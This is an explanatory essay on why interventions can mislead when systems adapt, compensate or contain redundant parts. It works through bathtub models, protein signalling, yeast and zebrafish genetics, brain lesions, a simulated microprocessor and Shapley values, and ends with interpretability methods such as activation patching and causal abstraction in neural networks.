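In 2005, the computer scientist Denver Dash warned that letting a system settle and then intervening on the resulting model can give a different answer from intervening on the system and then letting it settle. Learning the model from data does not remove the problem. Blom and Mooij report that Dash simulated bathtubs until they reached equilibrium and gave the data to a standard search method, which produced the same arrows as causal ordering.

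Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf proved in 2013 that the order makes no difference for suitably stable systems. In their method, each resting equation keeps the label of the variable whose rate of change it came from. "Inflow − Outflow = 0" is therefore still the depth's equation, even though it doesn't contain the depth. An intervention on the depth removes that equation and leaves "Outflow = Drain × Depth", so the outflow is 16.

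The work of Blom and colleagues reconciles the two results. A hard intervention on a set of equations has to specify which equation it replaces as well as which variable it fixes. Causal ordering matches variables to equations in a new way, and its arrows alone don't show which experiment "setting the depth" refers to. For the bathtub, one can imagine a tool for each case:

| How the depth stays at 8 | Equation replaced | Outflow |
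|---|---|---|
| Someone adds water from a bucket as needed | 3 | 16 |
| Someone plugs the drain, and water spills over an edge at height 8 | 4 | 10 |

The calculation that seemed wrong is therefore right for a bathtub with an overflow. Dash's warning still matters, because an experimenter who thinks only of "setting the depth" may choose the wrong calculation for the tool that sets it.

The ambiguity disappears when every variable affects its own rate of change. Each resting equation then ends up in the same group as the variable it came from. The nuclear protein in the clock affects its own rate of change, because the more of it there is, the faster it leaves the nucleus. The depth of the bathtub does not, because its rate of change is inflow minus outflow, with no term for depth.

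If the original labels are kept, the depth's equation becomes "Depth = Depth + Inflow − Outflow", so the graph has an arrow from the depth to itself. Blom and colleagues show that this graph doesn't show most of the independences among the resting values. For example, it doesn't show that the drain and the final outflow are unrelated, while the graph from causal ordering does. A modeller who needs to predict both experiments and correlations should keep the list of which equations determine which variables along with the arrows.

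### Reversed arrows in protein signalling

The same rematching of variables and equations can make methods that infer causes from data give wrong results. In the T-cell data of Sachs and colleagues, inhibiting the protein Mek affected Raf, although the accepted network has Raf acting on Mek. Blom and Mooij examined whether perfect adaptation could explain this.

Their model is a chain in which Ras activates Raf, Raf activates Mek and Mek activates Erk, while Erk inhibits the activation of Ras. They assume that the reactions that activate and deactivate Erk run close to full capacity. Their speed then hardly depends on how much active Erk there is, so Erk drops out of its own equation. With the values from their simulation, this leaves:

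```
dErk/dt = k × Mek − 0.84
```

At rest, active Mek must equal 0.84/k, however strong the outside stimulus is. A stronger stimulus permanently changes Erk, but Ras, Raf and Mek return to their old values. The inhibitor makes active Mek less effective at activating Erk, which lowers k. When k falls from 1.1 to 1.0, the resting level of active Mek rises from 0.76 to 0.84, and Raf and Ras also rise.

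In the resting state, Erk's equation determines Mek, Mek's determines Raf, Raf's determines Ras, and Ras's determines Erk. The arrows from causal ordering therefore run from Mek to Raf to Ras to Erk, which reverses the first part of the chain.

Blom and Mooij then tried a simple search method, Local Causal Discovery, on 500 simulated runs with varying values of k. The method concludes that X causes Y if the intervention is related to X, X is related to Y, and the intervention gives no further information about Y once X is known. It found a real pattern in the resting values, but concluded from it that Mek causes Raf, which is wrong according to the accepted network.

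The evidence from real cells is weaker. The Mek inhibitor raised active Raf and Mek and lowered Erk. A simple chain from Raf to Mek to Erk predicts a change only in Erk, while the adaptive model allows all three changes. But any negative feedback from Erk to the start of the chain could raise Raf when Mek is inhibited, with or without perfect adaptation. Blom and Mooij note that biologists now consider feedback from Erk to Raf very likely.

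The search method found no reversed arrow in the real data. At the 1% significance level, Raf was still related to the inhibitor once Mek was known. This relation was much weaker than the one between Mek and the inhibitor once Raf was known, as expected if adaptation were nearly perfect. Blom and Mooij say, however, that strictly no conclusion follows from this difference. Both models also wrongly predict that Mek and Erk are related within each condition. Neither model easily explains the effects of another chemical in the experiment, which is supposed to activate the chain but left Mek much lower than the usual stimulus did.

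The simulation shows that perfect adaptation can produce reversed arrows, so it is a possible reason for them. Measurement error can also produce them. Blom and Mooij do not claim that their model is realistic, and they point out that a model with so many parameters can fit many different patterns in data.

### What to measure

The most direct way to detect perfect adaptation is to make a lasting change to an input and measure the response repeatedly, starting soon after the change. In the bathtub, the outflow is within 1% of its old value after five minutes, so someone who took a reading every ten minutes would probably miss the response. The change has to last because most stable systems return to normal after a short pulse ends. A system shows adaptation only if the response returns to its old value while the change is still in force.

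It also helps to measure whatever might be compensating. If the outflow is the same as before but the water is twice as deep, the drain matters. An experimenter who can control the compensating variable can also hold it fixed. If someone halved the drain and scooped out water to keep the depth at 5, the flow through the drain would be 5 for as long as the scooping continued. This reveals the direct effect that the rise in depth would otherwise hide.

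Sometimes only resting values are available, as when measuring a cell destroys it. Blom and Mooij prove that either of two results then shows that a system is capable of perfect adaptation, provided that the system meets the conditions of their theorem and the intervention changes a known equation:

- The variable whose rate of change the equation describes keeps its old resting value. Putting a grate over the drain changes the equation for the outflow, but the final outflow stays at 10.
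- A variable changes that is not a descendant of the target in the graph of the resting values. Rain changes the equation for the depth, which has no descendants in that graph, but the final outflow rises to 12.

To use the second result, an experimenter must first learn part of the graph from undisturbed data, which requires assuming that the data are faithful to the graph of the resting values. Both results also depend on knowing what the intervention does. A drug that never reached its target would leave the target's resting value unchanged, and a fat-handed drug, which also acts directly on other variables, could change a variable that is not a descendant of the target.

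## Redundant, compensating and interacting parts

In the bathtub, the rising water hid the effect of the drain. A part's effect can also go unnoticed because another part does the same job. Suppose a cellar has two pumps, either of which is strong enough to keep it dry. If 1 stands for a working pump and for a dry cellar, the equation is:

```
Dry = 1 if Pump 1 = 1 or Pump 2 = 1, and 0 otherwise
```

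| Pumps removed | Dry |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Pump 1 | 1 |
| Pump 2 | 1 |
| Both | 0 |

Both pumps are direct causes of the dry cellar, but removing either one while the other works changes nothing, so someone who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. The direct effect of pump 1 is 0 when pump 2 works and 1 when it doesn't. Redundancy doesn't require any coefficients to match, as cancelling routes do, and engineers often build it in on purpose.

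A long enough experiment may reveal the effect of removing a part that has a backup. If pump 2 breaks down on 10% of days, a cellar without pump 1 will flood on about 10% of days. Removing both pumps is quicker, but the number of possible combinations grows fast with the number of parts. A system with 10 parts has 10 single removals, 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations in all, counting the intact system, and one with 20 parts has more than a million combinations. Testing every pair may not be enough, because if three parts can each do the job alone, the output stops only when all three are missing.

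### Pairs of mutations in yeast

More than 80% of the genes in baker's yeast are non-essential, meaning that the cell can survive without them. *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models* takes this as a sign of widespread redundancy, though some of these genes may matter only in conditions that the laboratory doesn't provide. In 2016, Costanzo and colleagues published the results of combining mutations in nearly all the yeast genes, two at a time. *mSphere of Influence*, a commentary on the work, puts the number of pairs at about 23 million.

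Geneticists usually predict the growth of a double mutant by multiplying the growth rates of the two single mutants, with normal growth as 1. The interaction is the difference between the actual growth and this prediction:

```
Interaction = growth of double mutant − growth of mutant 1 × growth of mutant 2
```

If the single mutants grow at 0.9 and 0.8, the double mutant should grow at 0.72. If it grows at only 0.4, the interaction is −0.32. Two genes that back each other up as the pumps do would have an interaction of −1, because each single mutant grows normally and the double mutant dies.

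The yeast data contain about 550,000 negative interactions, according to *Humanized yeast genetic interaction mapping predicts synthetic lethal interactions of FBXW7*. That is just over 2% of the pairs, so an investigator who tests pairs at random will rarely find one. A negative interaction also doesn't prove that one gene backs up the other. Essential genes, which researchers study in weakened forms, had especially many interactions, but they can't have a full backup because losing one of them kills the cell. Two mutations that each weaken the same vital process can do more harm together than the formula predicts, even if neither gene can replace the other.

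The size of an interaction also depends on the rule for combining single effects. If two mutants each grow at half the normal rate, multiplying the rates predicts that the double mutant will grow at a quarter of the normal rate, while adding the losses predicts no growth. If the double mutant does grow at a quarter of the normal rate, there is no interaction by the first rule and a positive one by the second.

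Removals can interact even in a linear system. In the A, B, C system without the feedback loop, let "removing" a variable mean setting it to 0:

| Removed | C | Change in C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | – |
| A | 2 | −2 |
| B | −3.5 | −7.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | −3.5 |

The single changes add up to −9.5, but removing both variables lowers C by only 3.5. The difference of 6 is A's effect on C through B. Each single removal eliminates this effect, so adding the two changes counts it twice. An interaction between removals therefore doesn't show that the equations contain a term such as A × B.

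### Backup, reorganisation and wider disturbance

A dry cellar after the removal of pump 1 has at least two possible explanations. Pump 2 may have been running all along, or it may have been off until a float switch started it. The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose pump 1 has a blocked hose and contributes nothing, but pulling it out blows a fuse that also supplies pump 2. The cellar floods, and pump 1 looks essential. Checking pump 2 as well as the floor separates these cases:

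| | Pump 2 after the removal | Cellar |
|---|---|---|
| Standing backup | Runs as before | Stays dry |
| Reorganisation | Starts or speeds up | May flood briefly, then dries |
| Wider disturbance | Stops | Floods until someone replaces the fuse |

The zebrafish genes *smyd1a* and *smyd1b* provide an example of a standing backup, though an incomplete one. Both make proteins found in skeletal and heart muscle. *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* reports that fish without *smyd1b* develop muscle disease and that *smyd1a* does not become more active to make up for the loss. When researchers raised the activity of *smyd1a*, the muscles recovered. So *smyd1a* can substitute for *smyd1b*, but its normal level is too low.

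The brain has a similar pair of parts for moving the eyes, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Electrically stimulating either one makes a monkey's eyes jump. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, destroying one impairs eye movements only temporarily, while destroying both causes a lasting impairment. The temporary impairment suggests that the remaining structure needs time to take over fully.

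### A zebrafish gene that is safer to break than to suppress

Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, studied *egfl7*, a gene for which knockdown, the weaker intervention, did more harm than mutation. The gene makes a protein involved in forming blood vessels. They mutated it so that zebrafish could make only a short, faulty version of the protein. These mutants looked normal and grew into fertile adults, although a few (fewer than 5%) had brain bleeding as larvae.

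In other embryos, the team left the gene intact and injected a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that stops the cell from making protein from the gene's messenger RNA. The injection reduced the protein by about 80% and caused severe blood vessel defects.

One explanation was that the morpholino was toxic, which would make it a fat-handed intervention. To test this, the team injected it into the offspring of parents that each had one working and one faulty copy of the gene. A quarter of the offspring should have no working copy, and therefore no normal protein for the morpholino to remove. If toxicity caused the defects, these embryos should suffer as often as the rest. Among 32 injected embryos with defects, the numbers were:

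| Working copies of *egfl7* | Expected from toxicity alone | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 8 | 17 |
| One | 16 | 12 |
| None | 8 | 3 |

At half the dose, only 1 of 42 defective embryos was a full mutant, so the morpholino was causing most of the damage through *egfl7*. At two or four times the original dose, the morpholino also activated the gene *p53*, a common sign of side effects. According to *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, a 2024 review, such side effects often explain why morpholinos and mutations give different results.

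Rossi and colleagues then compared more than 6,000 proteins in mutant and normal embryos. Only Emilin3a, which shares a functional domain with the missing protein, differed significantly. The mutants had more than five times as much of it, but the morpholino did not raise its level. When the team injected RNA for Emilin proteins along with the morpholino, a significant proportion of the embryos did not develop the circulation defects, so these proteins can at least partly replace the missing one.

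This looks like the kind of reorganisation that critics of modularity have in mind, but later work pointed to another cause. El Brolosy (2019) concluded that the response starts with the decay of the mutant gene's faulty RNA and not with the loss of the protein. If a mutation removes the whole gene, there is no faulty RNA to decay. Such mutants don't compensate in this way, and they have more severe defects. Applied to *egfl7*, this gives two routes:

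```
Mutation → less Egfl7 protein → more vessel defects
Mutation → decaying RNA → more Emilin → fewer vessel defects
```

The second route makes the mutation a fat-handed intervention on the protein. A carefully dosed morpholino therefore gives a cleaner test of what the protein does, even though it removes less of the protein.

El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation*, looked for the steps by which RNA decay activates compensating genes. In mouse cells, certain mutations in the gene *Actg1* raise the activity of a related gene, *Actg2*. The team added a working copy of *Actg1* to the mutant cells to rule out a lack of its protein as the cause. They then disabled other genes across the genome to see which ones the response needed. Removing the protein ILF3 lowered *Actg2* activity in the mutant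 cells but not in normal ones. The faulty RNA decayed as before, so ILF3 probably acts after the decay.

It is still uncertain how general this response is. *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events* lists evidence from zebrafish, worms, silkworms, mice and human cells, but notes researchers still disagree about exactly what triggers it. A 2026 study of wild yeast, *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation*, found signs of the RNA decay but no evidence of the compensation.

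### Silencing a brain area and destroying it

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) compared temporarily silencing a brain area with permanently damaging it. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. They then injected five rats with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, in the part of the motor cortex that controls the forelimb, and the rats performed much worse. Earlier experiments had shown that rats could still perform the skill 5 to 10 days after researchers destroyed the same area. In one rat that received both treatments, the drug disrupted performance, but ten days after the permanent damage the rat pressed the lever as well as before.

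The team found the same pattern in zebra finches. A brain area called Nif sends signals to another area, HVC, which controls song timing. The researchers destroyed Nif in five birds, which sang normally when they started singing again two days later. They injected the drug muscimol into Nif in five others, which sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds. Injecting the same dose just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the abnormal songs were not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

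To see what happened during those two days, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC on the same side. They analysed the four of 11 birds in which the damage covered more than 80% of Nif. Spontaneous activity in HVC dropped sharply and then recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, but by the second day the song was back to normal. By the third day, HVC's activity during singing had also returned to its old pattern.

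Relearning can't explain the recovery in the first group of birds, because they hadn't sung in the meantime. Each bird also recovered its own song, so the information needed to produce it must have survived outside Nif. In a simulation of HVC, neurons that adjusted their own sensitivity after losing their usual input produced a similar recovery. Otchy and colleagues say they can't exclude other mechanisms, and they hadn't identified the circuits that recovered in the rats.

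They describe Nif's role in singing as "permissive", meaning that HVC normally needs Nif's activity but no information from it. An "instructive" area would supply information that the rest of the system lacks. The causal graph Nif → HVC → Song doesn't distinguish these two roles. Silencing Nif wasn't fat-handed in the strict sense, because it affected the song only through Nif. The model would correctly predict the first hour, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that Nif stores part of the song.

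In *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Reardon (2015) reports that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, was not surprised by the results. He thinks the brain works on several time scales, so any one manipulation may reveal only part of how it works.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

In biology, researchers rarely know the true mechanism well enough to check what removals reveal about it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore used a chip whose workings engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502 from early home computers. They simulated its 3,510 transistors, removed them one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start three video games:

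| Result of removing the transistor | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| Only one or two games start | 385 |

Disabling some transistors stopped only *Donkey Kong*. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and a game fails if it needs the missing operation. Another game might need different operations. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that the transistors are specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

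The 1,565 removals without an effect are just as hard to interpret. A transistor in this group may have a backup, the three games may not use it, or removing it may cause errors that don't prevent a game from starting. Jonas and Kording suggest that a simpler task, such as repeating one arithmetic operation, might have given more meaningful results. They also doubt that removing larger pieces would be enough. Losing the graphics chip shows roughly where the system makes its pictures, but not how.

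In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) draw a different lesson from the experiment. They argue that removing elements one at a time is part of the problem, and that investigators should remove them in many combinations.

### Shapley values

To summarise so many removals, Fakhar and Hilgetag use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. Imagine starting with every part missing and adding the parts back in some order. Each part gets credit for the change in output when it arrives. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

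```
Value of part i = (1 / n!) × Σ (output with S and i − output with S)
```

Here n is the number of parts, the sum runs over all n! orders, and S is the set of parts that come before i in each order. Parts with identical roles get equal values, and a part that never changes the output gets 0. The values add up to the whole system's output minus its output when every part is missing.

The two pumps can be added in only two orders. In each order, the first pump added makes the cellar dry and gets a credit of 1, and the second gets 0. Each pump comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. This is an improvement on removing one pump at a time, which made it look as if neither pump mattered.

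However, the value alone doesn't show that the pumps are redundant. Compare a cellar that stays dry only if both pumps work:

| | Either pump is enough | Both pumps are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing one pump | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each pump | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | −1 | 1 |

The last row gives the pair's joint contribution minus what each part contributes when the other is missing, a measure that Fakhar and Hilgetag also apply. This is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the redundant pumps and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the pumps that need each other.

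Fakhar and Hilgetag tested the approach on a network with 19 units and 51 connections, which they had evolved to play the game *Space Invaders*. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. Testing every combination of connections would have taken more than two million billion experiments, so they sampled 1,000 random orderings of the connections.

Single removals gave a strange result. One unit stood for the action "do nothing" and had an inhibitory connection to itself. Removing only this connection did more damage than removing any other. Yet removing the whole unit, with all 11 of its connections, did no harm. The explanation involved a second connection, through which an input excited the unit. Simplified to 1 for normal play and 0 for freezing, the results were:

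| Self-inhibition | Exciting input | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 1 |
| Removed | Present | 0 |
| Present | Removed | 1 |
| Removed | Removed | 1 |

Without the self-inhibition, the input drove the unit so strongly that the network kept selecting the option to do nothing. Removing the input as well stopped this. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect, and first described it in cats. The A, B, C system has a milder version, in which removing B lowers C from 4 to −3.5 and then removing A raises it to 0.5.

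In the simplified table, the self-inhibition has a Shapley value of 0.5 and the input has a value of −0.5. The values from the full network had the same signs. Removing the input alone made little difference, so single removals did not reveal its harmful role.

Whether single removals give a biased ranking, as Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude, depends on the question. Removing the "do nothing" unit from the intact network is harmless, so a single removal gives the right answer to someone who wants to know only that. A Shapley value averages a part's contribution over systems with many other parts missing. With 51 connections, an average of 25 others are absent when a connection's contribution is measured, so the value may give little information about the intact system.

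In the A, B, C system, A's Shapley value is −1, the average of its direct effect (−4), used when B is missing, and its total effect (2), used when B is present. No single experiment in the table would produce a change of 1.

You also can't tell what a part does from its Shapley value, as Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge. They used the values to decide where to look, then found out why the network froze by examining the activity of individual units. In the microprocessor, Shapley values might rank the transistors better for *Donkey Kong*, but they would not reveal that a group of transistors adds numbers. The method therefore answers only part of Jonas and Kording's criticism.

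### Choosing which removals to make and when to measure

Temporary silencing shows whether a system needs a part's activity at that moment, while permanent removal shows whether the system can eventually manage without it. Doing both is worthwhile where possible, in the same animal if the order allows it. If only the temporary intervention does harm, the part may be permissive, or a backup may need time to take over. Preventing practice during recovery after removal helps rule out relearning. For genes, researchers can compare partial suppression, a small mutation and deletion of the whole gene. Giving the suppressing agent to animals that already lack the gene's product is a good test for the agent's side effects.

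Removing one part at a time is a sensible start, provided that the experimenter measures the other parts as well as the output. If a second part becomes more active, as Emilin3a did, the next experiment should remove both. A standing backup won't show this increase, so the experimenter has to look for parts with a similar structure or the same targets. The experimenter can also remove all the candidates except one. With two redundant pumps, this shows immediately that either is enough. Random combinations and Shapley values are more practical in simulations. Fakhar and Hilgetag consider exhaustive combined removals in living brains out of reach for now.

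Measuring early leaves less time for compensation but doesn't rule it out. *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* describes how activity in monkeys' premotor cortex changed on both sides of the brain as soon as silencing the motor cortex began to impair their movements. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in mice where silencing one group of cells in the hippocampus immediately activated cells that had been quiet. Parts of a language model can compensate for a missing part within a single run.

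Late measurements have the opposite problem. In the finches, a single recording on the third day would have shown HVC working normally, with no sign that it had ever depended on Nif. Repeated measurements are therefore as useful here as they were for the bathtub.

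## Intervening on the parts of a neural network

Unlike the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied, a trained neural network has internal workings that nobody designed, so its units have no assigned functions. Researchers can read all its equations and overwrite any value inside it, but it is difficult to find which internal states, if any, correspond to variables that people can understand.

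### The network as a causal model

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers, arranged in layers. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small one as structural equations:

```
H1     = f1(Input)
H2     = f2(H1)
Output = f3(H2)
```

H1 and H2 are lists of activations, the values that the units (or neurons) in a layer take for a given input. A typical unit multiplies each value it receives by a number called a weight, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors.

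Most large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads add information copied from the positions of other tokens to these lists, and then a block of neurons called an MLP processes each position separately and adds its result. The model predicts the next token from the final numbers at the last position.

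Several problems from earlier sections don't arise in neural networks. The equations have no noise terms, so the same input and intervention always give the same result. Nothing unmeasured can interfere, which is why Geiger, Lu and colleagues call networks "completely closed and controlled systems" in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). Overwriting one activation leaves every other equation as it was, so the model is modular in variables. Later layers may still compensate for the change, but only through the same equations as before. A single pass also has no feedback loops, because each layer depends only on earlier ones.

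Generating text does involve feedback, because a program adds each predicted token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. One can unroll this loop into time steps, as with the fatty-acid model, with one pass per step. If the program picks tokens at random according to their predicted probabilities, each choice needs a noise term. Measuring an intervention's effect on only the next token avoids these complications.

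Choosing the variables is the hard part. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they help represent several unrelated concepts. Overwriting such a neuron directly sets only that neuron, but it is a fat-handed intervention on any single concept because it can also disturb the others. A concept may also be spread over many neurons. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) therefore treat every proposed division of a network into meaningful parts as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

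### Ablation

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a part's contribution. Something has to take the place of the part's output, and the result can depend heavily on the choice. Suppose a unit has an average value of 10 and is 11 for the current input, and a later layer calculates:

```
Output = 3 × Unit − 25
```

| Replacement | Unit | Output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
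| None | 11 | 8 | – |
| Its average | 10 | 5 | −3 |
| Its value for another input | 9 | 2 | −6 |
| Zero | 0 | −25 | −33 |

During training, the later layer has adjusted to a unit that is always close to 10, and the −25 offsets most of the unit's usual contribution. Replacing the unit with zero removes that usual contribution too, so the unit seems very important. Replacing the unit with its average shows only how much its value for this input matters compared with a typical value.

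Replacing a unit's value with its average can also be misleading. If the value is always either 0 or 20 and averages 10, the replacement gives later layers a value they never normally receive. Using the unit's value from another input avoids this problem for a single unit, but the result then depends on the input chosen, so one has to repeat the experiment with many inputs.

Ablation can show that an output depends on a part, subject to the previous section's warnings about backups and interactions. It shows little about what information the part carries.

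### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run with the value it had in another. Pearl's method for finding an indirect effect is a patch of this kind. In the A, B, C system, C is 4 when A is 1 and 6 when A is 2. But copying B's value from the run where A is 2 into the run where A is 1 raises C to 10.

An experimenter can run a network on any number of versions of an input, so patching can measure indirect effects directly, which an ordinary drug trial cannot do. A variant called path patching sends the copied value only along chosen routes.

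The size of a patch's effect can depend on the direction of the patch. With the extra term A × B, copying B from the run with A = 1 into the run with A = 0 raises C by 6, while copying it the other way lowers C by 8.

With language models, researchers often use two prompts that differ in one detail. A common test sentence is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". If Mary gives the drink instead, the answer should be "John". The experimenter runs the second prompt, copies in the output of one attention head from the first, and measures how much more strongly the model now predicts "Mary" than "John". Asiaee gives a standard way to scale the result, where the run that supplies the value is called clean and the run that receives it is called corrupted:

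```
Recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)
```

If the clean score is 4, the corrupted score is −4 and the patched score is 2, the recovery is 6 / 8 = 0.75. Asiaee then limits the recovery to the range from 0 to 1, which makes statistical guarantees easier to obtain but can hide a competing route. In the A, B, C system, patching B gives a recovery of (10 − 4) / (6 − 4) = 3. Limiting this to 1 would make it look as if B carried the whole effect and nothing opposed it.

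### Interchange interventions

A patch becomes more informative when a simpler model predicts its exact result. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it first adds x and y, and then adds z:

```
S      = x + y
Output = S + z
```

Suppose that some internal state of the network stands for S. For the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. For (4, 5, 6), S is 9. Copying the state from the second run into the first should therefore give 9 + 3 = 12. This is an interchange intervention: one makes the same swap in the network and in the simpler model, and checks whether the outputs agree. (Some researchers, including Geiger and colleagues in *Causal Abstraction*, use "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms.)

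Other hypotheses about the state predict other results. The last column uses a different source input:

| What the state stands for | Patched from (4, 5, 6) | Patched from (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 20 |
| x only | 9 | 9 |
| y only | 9 | 11 |
| z only | 9 | 12 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

With the first source input, the experimenter cannot tell the single numbers apart, because each is 3 higher than in (1, 2, 3). With the second, the experimenter can distinguish all six hypotheses. A single correct prediction is still weak evidence, so the experimenter should try many pairs of inputs. If the numbers run from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs.

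Patching differs from probing, in which researchers train a separate model to read information from a network's activations. A probe might find z in the state that stands for x + y because the two are correlated, even if no later layer uses z from that state. Patching changes the state, so it can show whether the change affects the network's output.

Geiger and colleagues first used the method on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. One network, based on the language model BERT, answered 88% of the test questions correctly and partly matched a tree-shaped model of the logic. An older type of network answered 46% correctly and showed no such structure.

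### Causal abstraction

Interchange interventions test for causal abstraction, a relation in which interventions on a simple model have the same results as the matching interventions on a detailed one. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues gave a general definition in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). In the version for systems without chance, let L be the detailed model and H the simple one. The definition needs two maps. The map τ translates a complete state of L into values for the variables of H, and ω translates each relevant intervention on L into one on H. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every such intervention i:

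```
τ(solution of L under i) = solution of H under ω(i)
```

In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result has to give the same answer as translating the intervention and then solving the simple model. In the addition example, i is the patch and ω(i) is do(S = 9). Translating the patched network's state gives S = 9, z = 3 and an output of 12, and solving the simple model gives the same values.

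Two further conditions prevent trivial matches. Every intervention on H that the claim covers must have a counterpart in L. The map ω must also preserve order, so that if one intervention on L includes everything another does and more, the same is true of their translations.

In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern added to this definition the requirement that each variable of H correspond to its own group of variables in L. They called the result constructive abstraction. It divides the variables of L into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of H, plus a group for any variables that H leaves out. Each variable of H also has a rule for computing its value from its group. The groups and rules make up the alignment map. Total cholesterol meets the requirement only when LDL and HDL have the same effect on the outcome. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*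 (2026) describes constructive abstraction as perhaps the central notion in the field and especially useful for AI models.

A constructive abstraction can have far fewer arrows than the network. Every unit in a layer may receive input from every unit in the previous layer, yet S depends only on x and y. The state that stands for S may change slightly with z, as long as those changes don't affect the output.

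In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues use an example small enough to check completely. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The simple model has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, and it compares the two. With three possible shapes, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. That gives 81² = 6,561 ways to swap in a state from one other input, and 81³ = 531,441 ways to swap both variables using two other inputs. Geiger and colleagues chose the weights of a small network by hand so that it matched the simple model in every case, and they confirmed the match by computer.

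The alignment map can also fail before any patching. If two inputs produce the same internal state but require different values of the simple model's variable, no rule can determine that variable's value from the state.

### Scoring partial agreement

Real networks rarely match a simple model in every case, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the simple model give the same output. When both runs use the same input, the intervention changes nothing, and the accuracy is the rate at which the two models agree without any intervention.

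How good a score is depends on the task. If half of the swaps should leave a yes-or-no answer unchanged, patching an irrelevant unit scores about 50%. In the addition task, hardly any wrong state would score that well.

The score also depends on which interventions the experimenter samples. Asiaee points out that swapping each variable with probability 0.1 tests a milder claim than swapping each with probability 0.5. He also recommends reporting the statistical uncertainty. By his formula, estimating the accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 randomly chosen tests, and estimating it to within 1 point takes about 18,400. The formula applies only if the experimenter fixes the number of tests in advance instead of stopping when the result looks good.

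### Distributed alignment search

So far, the state that stands for S has been in a place of its own. Suppose instead that the network spreads S and z across two units:

```
Unit 1 = 0.6S − 0.8z
Unit 2 = 0.8S + 0.6z
Output = −0.2 × Unit 1 + 1.4 × Unit 2
```

The output is still S + z. But patching from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) no longer gives 12, whichever units one chooses:

| Patched | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
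|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.6 | 4.2 | 6 |
| Unit 1 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 5.76 |
| Unit 2 | −0.6 | 10.8 | 15.24 |
| Both units | 0.6 | 10.8 | 15 |

An experimenter who tested only whole units would conclude that the network does not compute x + y. Yet the sum is there, as a direction. If one plots the two units as the axes of a graph, each state is a point. The value of S is how far the point lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8):

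```
0.6 × Unit 1 + 0.8 × Unit 2 = S
```

This gives 3 for the first input and 9 for the second. Patching only S means moving the first point by 9 − 3 = 6 along that direction, which adds 3.6 to unit 1 and 4.8 to unit 2. The units become 3 and 9, and the output is −0.6 + 12.6 = 12, as the simple model predicts. The value of z does not change, because it lies along a perpendicular direction.

Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method, which works as follows:

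1. The experimenter chooses a simple model, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and the number of directions to look for.
2. The search starts with arbitrary directions and patches the network along them, using many pairs of inputs.
3. It compares each output with the one the simple model predicts, and adjusts the directions slightly to reduce the errors. The network's own weights stay fixed.
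4. After many rounds, the experimenter measures the interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that the search did not use.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as activation patching in transformed coordinates, with some directions for activity that does not affect the behaviour. A later version of the method, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many directions a variable needs.

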